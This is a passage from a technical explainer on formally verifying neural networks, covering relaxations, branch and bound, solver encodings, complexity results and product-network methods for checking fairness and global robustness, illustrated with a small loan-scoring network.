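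The standard remedy is to enclose the neuron's output between straight lines. Let z be the input of an unstable ReLU, with lower limit l below zero and upper limit u above it, and let h be its output. The graph of ReLU runs flat from the point (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The smallest convex shape that contains this graph is the triangle with those three corners. Two of its sides give h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. The third runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), so it climbs by u over a distance of u − l, and it gives:

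h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

This is the triangle relaxation. In the example l = −0.1 and u = 0.5, so h2 is at most 0.5(x − d + 0.1)/0.6, or 5/6 of (x − d + 0.1). The first neuron is still positive throughout, so:

score ≥ 2x − d − 5/6 (x − d + 0.1) = 7/6 x − 1/6 d − 1/12

The right-hand side is lowest at the lowest income, 0.45, and the highest debt, 0.55. It equals 0.35 there, so the verifier returns yes.

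The relaxation loses no precision in this example. For any ε between 0.1 and 0.26, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.8 − 3ε, which is the actual score at that corner of the square. The bound reaches 0.25 at an ε of about 0.183, the known limit for this applicant. In larger networks the bounds are looser, because the limits l and u for a deep neuron come from relaxed bounds on earlier layers, and the slack grows from layer to layer.

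### Splitting what the bounds leave open

Branch and bound handles loose bounds by splitting the question into subproblems. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes the procedure as a loop over a list of unresolved subproblems, which starts with the original question. In each round, the tool takes a subproblem from the list and searches it for a counterexample. If it finds one, it stops and answers no. Otherwise, it computes a lower bound on how far the correct class stays ahead of every other class. If the bound is above zero, the subproblem is settled. If not, the tool splits the subproblem in two and adds both halves to the list. The answer is yes if the list becomes empty, and unknown if the time limit passes first.

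With this procedure, the ε = 0.1 question needs three pieces instead of four. Halving the income range gives an upper half that the tool can discard, because its score is at least 0.3. The lower half has a bound of 0.2, and halving its debt range raises the bound to 0.3 in both parts.

The tool can also split on a neuron. For ε = 0.15, it would treat the cases x − d < 0 and x − d ≥ 0 separately. In the first case, h2 is zero, so the score equals h1, which is at least 0.35. In the second, the score equals the income, which is at least 0.45. Each case is linear, so the triangle is no longer needed.

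Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. Halving every input once divides the applicant's square into four pieces, but it would divide the input box of a small colour image with 3,072 values into 2^3072 pieces. De Palma and colleagues therefore split on neurons, which they consider more effective for inputs with many dimensions. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small networks and neurons on large ones. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits both inputs and neurons at once.

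The number of cases can also grow exponentially with neuron splitting, since n unstable neurons have up to 2^n combinations of on and off. The order of splitting matters a great deal, because a good choice can settle whole branches early. Testing every candidate would take too long, because the tool would have to solve two subproblems for each. Fukuda and colleagues describe the usual shortcut, which is to write the relaxed problem in its dual form, a standard reformulation in optimisation. The bound then becomes a sum with one term per neuron. Each term estimates how much that neuron's relaxation contributes, and the tool uses these terms to choose the neuron to split.

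ReluSplitter generates test cases for verifiers by taking an existing verification problem and rewriting the network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. For example, when ε = 0.1, the first loan neuron receives an input z between 0.5 and 1.1, so it is stable and outputs z. Replacing z with the equal expression 0.8 + ReLU(z − 0.8) − ReLU(0.8 − z) introduces two unstable ReLUs. The network's decisions are unchanged, but a verifier that splits on neurons has more work to do.

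### Constraint solvers and integer programming

The earliest tools for networks of useful size came from constraint solving. Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017) extends the simplex method, an algorithm that adjusts the values of variables until a set of linear inequalities holds. ReLU is not linear, so Reluplex gives each neuron one variable for its input and another for its output, and at first does not require the output to equal the ReLU of the input.

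For the loan question at ε = 0.2, the solver could begin with income 0.6, debt 0.4, ReLU inputs of 0.8 and 0.2, and both ReLU outputs at 0. These values satisfy every linear condition, including a score below 0.25, but the outputs should be 0.8 and 0.2. The solver corrects one mismatched input-output pair at a time and readjusts the other variables. It can end at income 0.4 and debt 0.6, with ReLU inputs of 0.2 and −0.2 and outputs of 0.2 and 0. These values satisfy every condition, so they are a counterexample. If a neuron's pair repeatedly needs correcting, the solver splits on that neuron. This method has the advantage of postponing splitting, which many neurons never need. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, is built on the same approach.

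Mixed-integer programming hands the same question to a general optimiser such as Gurobi, a commercial product that many verifiers use. An integer program is a list of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable neuron with limits l and u, the encoding uses a switch a that must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u × a

h ≤ z − l × (1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth conditions force h = z. If a = 0, the first and third force h = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The conditions therefore describe ReLU exactly. At ε = 0.15, the lowest loan score is 0.35 with the switch off and 0.45 with it on, so the overall minimum is 0.35.

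If the switch a may take any value between 0 and 1, the third and fourth conditions allow the highest h when a = (z − l)/(u − l). Substituting this value gives the upper side of the triangle, so dropping the whole-number requirement from the integer program produces the triangle relaxation. Optimisers solve this easier version first, then restore the requirement by branching. Tight limits l and u make the starting point better, so α,β-CROWN computes them with its own bounding method before it passes a smaller network to the integer solver.

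### Zonotopes and star sets

Another family of methods pushes an entire set of inputs through the network. A zonotope is a set described by a centre and several directions, along each of which a point may move by a limited amount. For ε = 0.15, the applicant's square is:

x = 0.6 + 0.15 e1 and d = 0.4 + 0.15 e2, with e1 and e2 anywhere between −1 and 1

Multiplying by weights and adding keeps this form exactly, and because e1 and e2 appear in both neurons, the tool retains the connection between them. Athavale and colleagues explain that each unstable ReLU adds one new direction, which stands for the error of approximating it by a line. In the loan network, h2 always lies between 5/6 of z and 5/6 of (z + 0.1). The zonotope follows the middle of this band and introduces e3 to cover its width. The score becomes, after rounding:

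score = 0.592 + 0.175 e1 − 0.025 e2 − 0.042 e3

Subtracting all three coefficients from the centre gives the lower bound, 0.35 again. The upper bound is 0.83, higher than the highest score in the square, 0.75, because the band is wider than the triangle on its lower side. But a computer can calculate zonotopes with a few matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly for many subproblems at once.

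Star sets also have a centre and directions, but they are more flexible because any linear inequalities can restrict movement along the directions. A star set can therefore represent the triangle itself, but the tool then has to solve linear programs to find each neuron's limits. The tool can also stay exact by splitting the set in two whenever a neuron is unstable and following both parts. The verifiers nnenum and NNV work this way.

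An exact analysis can return more than one counterexample. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, can construct the complete set of inputs that violate a property. For the loan applicant at ε = 0.2, this set is a triangle with incomes between 0.4 and 0.425 and debts between 0.55 and 0.6, covering about 0.4 per cent of the square. The lender could not learn from a plain "no" how small the affected region is.

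### Linear bounds with adjustable slopes

CROWN computes linear bounds by substitution, starting at the output and working back to the inputs. To keep this fast, it encloses each unstable neuron between one upper line and one lower line. The upper line is the top of the triangle. The lower line gives the bound h ≥ αz, where the slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. Ordinary CROWN sets α = 1 if the neuron's range extends further above zero than below it, and α = 0 otherwise.

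The approved applicant gives no occasion to use this lower line, since h2 enters the score with a minus sign and a lower bound on the score needs an upper bound on h2. A refused applicant does. Take someone with income 0.2, debt 0.24 and s = 0, who scores 0.16, and ask whether everyone within 0.04 also gets a refusal. The first neuron is always positive there, and the input of the second lies between −0.12 and 0.04. To prove the refusals, the tool has to show that the score stays below 0.25:

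score ≤ 2x − d − α(x − d)

CROWN chooses α = 0, which gives the bound 2x − d. This can reach 0.28, so the answer is unknown. With α = 1 the bound becomes x, which is at most 0.24, so the answer is yes. The α-CROWN method adjusts the slopes by gradient steps, much as training adjusts weights, to make the bound as tight as it can. Here, any slope above 0.75 is enough for a yes.

β-CROWN extends the method to branch and bound. Suppose the tool keeps α = 0 and splits on the second neuron. In the branch where x − d is at least zero, the score is x, and the tool has its proof. In the branch where x − d is negative, the score is 2x − d, and its bound over the whole square is still 0.28. The trouble is that this value occurs at income 0.24 and debt 0.2, where x − d is positive, so the point does not even belong to the branch. A bound calculation that ignores the condition of the branch will never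 notice.

The remedy is to write the condition into the bound. Since x − d is negative in this branch, subtracting β(x − d) for any β ≥ 0 can only raise the expression, so this is also a valid upper bound:

score ≤ 2x − d − β(x − d)

With β = 1 it is again at most 0.24, which settles the branch. β-CROWN optimises one such multiplier for every split, without calling a linear programming solver. The competition tool α,β-CROWN combines both methods and runs them on graphics processors. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that remove part of the slack without excluding any real solution.

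### Learning from failed branches

NeuralSAT, developed at George Mason University, uses a technique from solvers for logical formulas. When a branch fails, such a solver identifies which of its earlier choices caused the failure and records a rule, called a clause, that forbids repeating them.

Suppose a network has 20 unstable neurons, and the bounds show that no counterexample exists when neuron 3 is on and neuron 7 is off. Ordinary branch and bound may reach this combination repeatedly, under different settings of the other neurons. A tool with clause learning records the clause "neuron 3 is off or neuron 7 is on", which excludes a quarter of the roughly one million on-off patterns. In NeuralSAT, the logical part of the solver chooses the patterns, and the tool uses bounds to check whether a partial pattern can still contain a counterexample.

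Verifiers increasingly combine methods from different families. Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, uses bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, integer programming and optimised slopes together with branch and bound.

### Combining cheap and expensive methods

Some relaxations are tighter than the triangle relaxation but much slower to solve. Semidefinite programming, for instance, adds quadratic relations between neurons that linear conditions can't express. A tool can use more than one method, because a proof from any sound method is enough.

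Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, tested this idea on a classifier of handwritten digits. At most 48 per cent of the test images could be robust at the chosen ε. A semidefinite method alone proved 22 per cent robust in 156 minutes. Running a faster linear method first, and the semidefinite one on the images left over, proved 36 per cent robust in 72 minutes. The semidefinite method alone did worse because it often failed to converge on a solution. In principle it is the tighter method and should have proved everything that the linear one did.

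Proofs give a lower bound on the true share of robust images, and attacks give an upper bound. In this experiment the bounds are 36 and 48 per cent, so 12 per cent of the images are undecided.

### Which verifiers are complete

A network made only of linear operations and ReLUs has finitely many on-off patterns and is linear within each one. Any method that can go through all the patterns and solve each one exactly is therefore complete for such networks, given unlimited time and exact arithmetic. This covers Reluplex and Marabou, the integer encoding, exact star sets, and neuron splitting with either a linear solver or sufficiently well optimised β multipliers at the end. The same argument applies to other operations made of finitely many linear pieces, such as taking the maximum of several values. Methods that compute bounds without splitting are incomplete. SuperSimple, a deliberately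 basic entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, runs PGD, CROWN and α-CROWN in turn and returns unknown if none of them succeeds.

The argument fails for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, because splitting a curve into finitely many pieces doesn't make the pieces straight. Tools can still split a sigmoid neuron's range to tighten its bounds, which is often enough for a proof but isn't guaranteed to be.

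Splitting only the inputs is not always complete either, even for ReLU networks. For example, the loan network approves everyone with s = 0, an income of at least 0.25 and a debt of at most 0.2, because both neurons are always positive there and the score equals the income. But someone with an income of exactly 0.25 scores exactly 0.25, the minimum for approval. Interval arithmetic gives a slightly loose bound on any box that has width, so its lower bound on the score is below 0.25 for every box along that edge, however small. A tool that used only interval arithmetic and input splitting would keep splitting until it timed out.

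Completeness also has limited value when time is short. Ladner and colleagues describe a test in which α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions about image classifiers. It left 2,994 undecided overall, and 14 per cent of the questions about one of the six networks. De Palma and colleagues report an experiment on networks with roughly 230,000 ReLUs, in which each query had 60 seconds. After several hours of computing per image, the tool had found no counterexamples.

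### Why the worst case is expensive

The NP-completeness proof by Katz and colleagues translates a logical puzzle called 3-SAT into a network, which shows that ReLU verification is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or". The task is to find values for the variables that make every clause true.

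In the translation, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A negated variable becomes 1 minus that input. For a clause whose three terms have values r1, r2 and r3, *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) uses this formula:

1 − ReLU(1 − r1 − r2 − r3)

The formula gives 1 if at least one term is 1, because the ReLU then outputs 0, and it gives 0 if all three terms are 0. For example, the clause "A or B or not C" is false only when A and B are false and C is true, and the formula then gives 1 − ReLU(1 − 0 − 0 − 0) = 0.

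Inputs between 0 and 1 could cheat. Three variables allow eight different clauses, and no assignment makes all eight true. But if every input is 0.5, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, and every clause counts as true. The network therefore needs a second part that detects such values. For an input r, this expression is zero at 0 and 1 and positive everywhere in between:

0.5 − ReLU(r − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − r)

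The SAT ReLU benchmark in VNN-COMP uses networks of this type. Its developer, Edoardo Manino, generated 100 random formulas, half of them satisfiable, with up to 100 variables and five times as many clauses. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, which is at most 700. The verifier looks for an input where the first output is at least 1, meaning that all clauses are true, and the second is at most 0, meaning that all inputs are 0 or 1. Such an input exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

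A verifier that always answered in polynomial time (within some fixed power of the query's size) could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, in polynomial time. Restricting the network doesn't help much. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

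*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that these networks can stay hard to verify when their weights are changed slightly at random. Unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time, no sound and complete verifier is fast on average over the noise for every starting network. The proof turns a logical formula into a network with four ReLUs per clause, whose highest output is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together. It then adds random noise to every weight. If the formula is either satisfiable or has at least a tenth of its clauses false under every assignment, a small fixed amount of noise almost never changes the verifier's correct answer. The theorem doesn't show that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

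### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness does not establish how slow the best algorithm must be. For more precise estimates, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT with n variables must grow at least like 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. According to the Computational Complexity blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows like n × log log n / √(log n), which is slower than any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) then gave another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered.

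ReLU verification remains NP-complete, because the proof of that never used the hypothesis. The new algorithms are also still far from polynomial. But at least one published set of lower bounds for verification depended on the hypothesis. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) studied the method of listing every region of the input space on which the network is linear. With s = 0, the loan network has three such regions, in which both neurons are on, only h1 is on, or neither is on.

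For a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of at most n neurons each, the number of regions grows at most like n^(dL). An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so this estimate comes to 50^30, or about 10^51. That is far fewer than the 2^300, or about 10^90, on-off patterns of its 300 neurons, but still too many to check one by one.

Froese and colleagues concluded that, under the hypothesis, listing the regions is essentially optimal. They translated a graph problem into verification. Given a graph whose nodes have k colours, the problem is to find k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. The translation produces a network with one hidden layer and only k inputs. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the graph problem must grow roughly like the number of nodes to the power of k, so the same bound applies to verification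 with d in place of k.

That argument no longer works, because its premise is false. Its conclusion may still be true, since losing one reason to rule out a faster verifier doesn't mean that one exists. Froese and colleagues also proved results that do not need the Exponential Time Hypothesis, including that the problem is "W[1]-hard" in the number of inputs, d. This means that an algorithm whose running time is a fixed power of the network's size, multiplied by a factor that depends only on d, would give similarly fast algorithms for a large class of problems that researchers believe have none. That belief used to follow from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but it must now be assumed separately.

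The new 3-SAT algorithms don't speed up verifiers either. Translating a verification query into 3-SAT means encoding the network's arithmetic bit by bit, which adds so many variables that the speedup may disappear. The algorithms are also impractical at any realistic size. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, from the parameters in OpenAI's paper, that its best algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

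## How can a tool check a property that compares two inputs?

The methods described so far search for one input whose output breaks a rule, but a counterexample to global robustness or to fairness for everybody is a pair of inputs. In a local robustness check, the given input determines the expected decision, so the tool can test a candidate by running the network once. Boetius and Leue point out that a property of the whole input space usually has no such reference point, so the tool has to search for both inputs together.

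The standard solution puts two copies of the network side by side and treats them as one larger network, called a product network. It takes a pair of inputs and returns a pair of outputs, so "both decisions agree" becomes an ordinary condition on the output of one network. Program verifiers use the same technique, called self-composition, to prove that a program does not leak a secret. They compare two runs with different secrets and check that an outsider would see the same result. Fairness has the same form, with the protected attribute in place of the secret.

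For exact fairness, both copies of the loan network receive the same income and debt, so the product network still has only two inputs that can vary. For global robustness, the two applicants may differ in every feature, which doubles the number of inputs. The number of ReLUs doubles in both cases, which squares the number of on-off patterns, from 2^300 to 2^600 for an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs.

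### Generating the pairs and testing the outputs

Many verifiers need the permitted inputs to form a box, but the pairs of applicants within 0.02 of each other do not form one. Boetius and Leue solve this with two small auxiliary networks whose weights they set by hand. A generator network maps every point of a box to a permitted pair. A test network takes the pair and the two outputs, and returns a number that is zero or more exactly when the condition holds. The verifier then has to prove that the combined network, made of the generator, the two copies of the original network and the test, never returns a negative number.

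To check fairness in the loan network, the generator takes an income x and a debt d and passes (x, d, 0) to one copy and (x, d, 1) to the other. Let a and b be the two scores minus the threshold of 0.25. The decisions agree if a and b are both positive or both negative, so the test network computes:

max(min(a, b), min(−a, −b))

The minimum of two numbers is at least zero only if both are, so it works as "and". The maximum is at least zero if either is, so it works as "or". ReLUs can compute both exactly, because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b). For income 0.3 and debt 0.1, a is 0.05 and b is −0.15. The test returns −0.05, which is negative, so the verifier has a counterexample. For income 0.6 and debt 0.4, the test returns 0.15, which passes.

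The test treats a score exactly at the threshold of 0.25 as both an approval and a refusal, so it misses violations in which one score is 0.25. Boetius and Leue note the same ambiguity for classes with tied scores.

For global robustness with a score limit, the box also contains a shift for each feature, here between −0.02 and 0.02. The generator outputs the original applicant and the shifted one. It has to clip the shifted values to the range from 0 to 1, or the verifier might report an applicant with an income of 1.01. Two ReLUs can clip a number z, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) equals z between 0 and 1, 0 below that range, and 1 above it. The test network returns the permitted score difference minus the actual one.

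A mistake in the generator changes the property being checked, as Boetius and Leue's example of monotonicity shows. Their generator puts two values of the chosen feature in order but lets all the other features vary freely. For the loan network, it would compare an applicant with income 0.3 and no debt to one with income 0.4 and a debt of 0.9. It would also compare two applicants with equal incomes in both orders, so their scores would have to be equal whatever their debts. Only a network that ignores every other feature satisfies that property. To express ordinary monotonicity, the generator must copy the other features from one input to the other.

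The construction needs a verifier that accepts networks of any shape, because the data now splits and rejoins. Boetius and Leue consider α,β-CROWN promising, but they report no experiments and expect that specialised methods will still be necessary.

### Writing the comparison in VNN-LIB

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could refer to only one network, so users had to merge the two copies of the network into one ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that the verifier then checks a different file from the deployed one and cannot transfer bounds from one copy to the other.

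In version 2.0, the user can declare the network twice. This query asks whether the loan network approves anyone with s = 0 whom it would refuse with s = 1:

```
(declare-network loan
  (declare-input X real [3])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network loan2
  (equal-to loan)
  (declare-input V real [3])
  (declare-output W real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
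(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (== V[0] X[0]))
(assert (== V[1] X[1]))
(assert (== X[2] 0.0))
(assert (== V[2] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[0] 0.25))
(assert (< W[0] 0.25))
```

The fifth and sixth conditions give both applicants the same income and debt, and the last two describe the violation. A correct verifier prints "sat" and could report income 0.3 and debt 0.1. Checking the opposite case, where the applicant is approved only with s = 1, requires a second query or an "or".

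The "equal-to" line means that both declarations refer to the same model file, not just to two files that compute the same function. The solver can then reuse results from one copy for the other, which Roy and colleagues expect to make it far more efficient. Another keyword, "isomorphic-to", declares two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Version 2.0 also handles networks with several inputs or outputs, such as an image and data about it, and lets a query restrict values inside the network.

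Tools do not yet support all of this. Ladner and colleagues report that some benchmarks in the extended track of VNN-COMP 2026 existed only in version 2.0. When a benchmark came in both versions, tools used the older one if they did not support a construct in the newer one.

### Small networks with an existing verifier

Athavale and colleagues tested the product network in 2024 by extending Marabou. They checked global robustness and fairness with the asymmetric confidence threshold κ, so a violation required at least one decision with confidence above κ. Marabou could not express which output is largest or that two classes differ, so they ran a separate query for each class.

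The main difficulty was softmax, because Marabou can guarantee an answer only for functions made of straight pieces. Athavale and colleagues first rewrite the confidence in the winning class as S(z − L). Here z is the winning score, S(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid, and L is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the other scores. With n classes, L lies between the largest of those other scores, M, and M + log(n − 1). They then replace the sigmoid with 35 straight segments that differ from it by at most δ. The tool uses the resulting low estimate of the confidence, and its error is at most:

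(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ

With two classes there is only one other score, so L = M and the error is 2δ, or 0.01 for the tool's δ of 0.005. The error is about 0.17 + 2δ for three classes and 0.5 + 2δ for ten. To certify a network at threshold κ, the tool must run its check at κ minus this error, and the soundness theorem applies only if the estimated confidence is above 0.5. For ten classes, κ would therefore have to exceed 1, but confidence cannot be greater than 1. The paper gives two to five outputs as the method's practical range.

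The experiments used four public datasets, with one network of up to 50 neurons trained on each. The German Credit network rates borrowers as good or bad risks, the Adult network predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the Law School network predicts who will pass the bar exam. The fourth network predicts reoffending from the COMPAS data, but it is not the commercial COMPAS algorithm that American courts use.

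To check robustness, Athavale and colleagues varied the permitted distance between the two inputs from 0.001 to 1. The German Credit network had counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7. They proved it robust at thresholds above 0.75, even for large distances, and a binary search found the 0.75 threshold in 45 seconds. They proved the other three networks robust at all thresholds above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less per query.

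The results for Adult and Law School are less reassuring than they look. In a two-class network, every input off the decision boundary has confidence above 0.5, so a threshold near 0.5 exempts almost nobody. If such a network passes the check at large distances, it either gives the same decision across very wide regions or is rarely confident. High accuracy doesn't rule this out. About three quarters of the people in the Adult dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a network that always predicted this would be nearly as accurate as the tested network, which was 77 per cent accurate. Athavale and colleagues warn that a network with low confidence can pass their check without being safe in any useful sense.

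The fairness results were:

| Network | Protected attribute | Threshold κ | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Gender | 0.5 | Yes | 10 seconds |
| German Credit | Age | 0.5 | Yes | 11 seconds |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | No | 7 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | No | 18 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | No | 26 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | Yes | 171 minutes |

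The German Credit proofs are strong because that network has two classes and a threshold of 0.5 exempts almost nobody. The COMPAS network has three classes, so the softmax error affects its results. Marabou reported a pair at a confidence of 0.99, but when Athavale and colleagues ran the network on it, the real confidence was 0.969. The pair is a genuine violation for thresholds below 0.969, but not at 0.99. The network is fair at thresholds of 0.999 and above, and its fairness between 0.969 and 0.999 is unresolved. A guarantee that starts at 0.999 may also cover very few defendants.

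### Why separate bounds are too weak

Marabou took 171 minutes for one proof about a very small network. Larger networks need faster methods, such as bound propagation, but these work badly if a tool applies them to each copy of the network separately.

Suppose the tool has to bound how much the protected attribute s can change an applicant's loan score, where income and debt each range from 0 to 1. With s = 0, interval arithmetic puts h1 between 0 and 2 and h2 between 0 and 1, so the score lies between −1 and 2. With s = 1, h2 can reach 1.2, so the score lies between −1.2 and 2. Subtracting the second range from the first puts the difference between −3 and 3.2, although no two scores of this network differ by that much.

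Better bounds on each copy would not solve the problem. The exact range of the score is 0 to 1 for s = 0 and −0.2 to 0.8 for s = 1. Subtracting these ranges still allows a difference anywhere from −0.8 to 1.2, because the subtraction doesn't require both scores to belong to the same person. It can compare a rich applicant in one copy with a poor one in the other.

The tool can avoid this by computing the difference between the copies at every neuron. The first neuron does not receive s, so its two values are equal. The second neuron's input is exactly 0.2 higher with s = 1. ReLU never reverses or widens a gap, so the neuron's two outputs differ by 0 to 0.2. The score is therefore 0 to 0.2 higher with s = 0, which is the exact range.

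This calculation proves that changing s from 0 to 1 never turns a refusal into an approval, which is half of exact fairness. The other half, that the change never turns an approval into a refusal, can fail only if the original score is at least 0.25 and below 0.45.

### Following the difference through the network

*Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) builds this idea into the description of the product network. A basic twin encoding connects only the input and output layers of the two copies. The interleaving version adds variables for the difference between the copies at every hidden neuron, before and after the ReLU, so a solver can limit these differences directly.

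Fukuda and colleagues describe how RaVeN, a later verifier, propagates such differences from layer to layer. At the input, every feature differs by at most ε. At each layer, the tool multiplies the differences by the weights, and the biases cancel out. At each ReLU, it needs a relaxation, because the output difference depends on whether the neuron is on in both copies, in one or in neither.

Let D be the difference between a neuron's inputs in the two copies, with lower limit l below zero and upper limit u above it. Let E be the difference between its outputs. RaVeN encloses E between two straight lines:

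l(u − D)/(u − l) ≤ E ≤ u(D − l)/(u − l)

In the loan network, with s fixed and ε = 0.02, the first neuron's input differs by at most 0.06 and the second's by at most 0.04. Adding these limits gives a bound of 0.1 on the score difference, but the actual maximum is 0.06.

Let Δx and Δd be the differences in income and debt. The difference in h1 is at most (2Δx − Δd + 0.06)/2 by the upper line, and the difference in h2 is at least (Δx − Δd − 0.04)/2 by the lower line. Subtracting the second bound from the first cancels Δd and leaves (Δx + 0.1)/2, which is at most 0.06 because Δx is at most 0.02. The lines are therefore enough to prove the exact limit for every pair of applicants at once.

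RaVeN also uses the bounds on each individual copy of the network. For example, if a neuron is off in both copies, its output difference must be zero. In larger networks the relaxation is still imprecise, so a pair of inputs that RaVeN reports as a violation may not actually violate the property. The user can check by running the network on both inputs.

### Splitting on differences

Fukuda and colleagues built SABRE (2026) to reduce this slack with branch and bound. It splits on whether a neuron's input is larger in the first copy or the second, whereas an ordinary tool would split on whether the neuron is on or off in one copy.

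A graph of E against D shows why this helps. ReLU never reverses or widens a gap, so E always lies between 0 and D, and the possible points form two triangles that touch at the origin. RaVeN's two lines enclose both triangles in a four-sided shape that also contains many impossible points. Fixing the sign of D leaves only one triangle, which straight lines describe exactly. In a tiny example network from the paper, splitting on an individual neuron limits the output difference to between −0.15 and 0.15. Splitting on a difference raises the lower limit to −0.067.

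SABRE is incomplete by design. Even the signs of all the differences may not determine whether the neurons are on. In the loan network, changing s from 0 to 1 always raises the second neuron's input by 0.2, so there is no sign left to split on. But the output rises by anything from 0 to 0.2, depending on the applicant. Fukuda and colleagues accept this incompleteness because hard problems usually have more differences to split on than the time limit allows.

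SABRE was tested on 817 problems. The task in each was to determine whether one chosen output could differ by more than a limit between two nearby inputs. SABRE first runs RaVeN and splits only if RaVeN fails. The table shows how many problems RaVeN solved and how many more were solved with each kind of splitting. For splitting on individual neurons, the table shows results for the better of the two versions tested.

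| Benchmark | Problems | RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by individual splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 of the problems, or 39 per cent. On CIFAR-10, SABRE added fewer solutions than individual splitting, mainly because of the smallest input distance, where it added 5 and the individual splitting methods added 16 each. At the largest distance, SABRE added 8 and they added 4. Fukuda and colleagues explain that small input distances leave little difference to split, and that the CIFAR-10 network has unusually many unstable neurons.

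The image problems are "global" only in the sense that the property compares two unknown inputs. Both images must lie in a small box around one known image, with each pixel's change capped at between 2 and 12 steps out of 256, so a proof covers only a tiny part of the space of images.

### Linking the copies in an integer program

VHAGaR, the verifier of Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, covers all possible images. It looks for the smallest confidence gap δ above which no permitted change can overturn a decision in favour of a chosen class. This condition must hold for every image, which an integer program can't express. VHAGaR therefore searches for the largest gap at which some permitted change still overturns the decision. The two gaps differ only by the smallest step the computer can represent.

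The integer program contains both copies of the network, each with its own on-off switches. While it runs, the optimiser keeps a lower and an upper limit on the answer. Each overturned decision it finds can raise the lower limit, and its proofs bring the upper limit down. For approvals by the loan network at ε = 0.02, both limits would converge on 0.06. If time runs out first, the user still knows the answer lies between them.

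VHAGaR narrows the search by linking neurons in the two copies. For example, if the permitted change blackens one pixel, every first-layer neuron that does not receive this pixel has the same value in both copies and needs only one switch. VHAGaR also runs an attack on a collection of images with different confidence gaps. It adjusts them all to raise the network's confidence while looking for permitted changes that still overturn the decision. The best result gives the optimiser a good lower limit from the start.

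Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compared VHAGaR with Marabou on image classifiers, with three hours per problem. The average gap between each tool's two limits was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou. These gaps are differences between raw scores, so they are useful for comparing tools on the same networks but have no fixed meaning as probabilities. VHAGaR was 78.6 times slower without the links and the attack.

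One experiment tested whether blackening a 3 × 3 pixel square in the middle of an image could cause a handwritten 2 to be classified as a 3. VHAGaR found the exact answer. The plain integer program left a gap of 10.1, and Marabou left one of 86.6. Methods that only sampled images gave a lower limit about a third of the true value, so they would have missed violations at much higher confidence.

### Differential zonotopes

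TwoSafe, which Athavale and colleagues published in 2026, pushes three zonotopes through the network together. Two describe the possible values in the two copies of the network, one for each input, and the third, the differential zonotope, describes the difference between them. In a small example from the paper, two copies of a network with two hidden neurons receive the same input, so their outputs must be equal. The differential zonotope gives a difference of exactly zero, while subtracting the two separate zonotopes allows a difference between −1 and 1, because each copy adds its own error term at an unstable neuron.

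For global robustness, the starting zonotopes must contain every pair of inputs within ε, and no others. If both copies used the same directions, the tool would only compare each input with itself and miss real violations. With entirely separate directions, the connection between the inputs would be lost. TwoSafe combines a large shared direction with a small separate one for each copy. For two incomes x and x′ between 0 and 1 with ε = 0.02, this gives:

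x = 0.5 + 0.49 e1 + 0.01 e2

x′ = 0.5 + 0.49 e1 + 0.01 e3

Each e lies between −1 and 1. Both incomes can take any value from 0 to 1, but their difference, 0.01 (e2 − e3), never exceeds 0.02.

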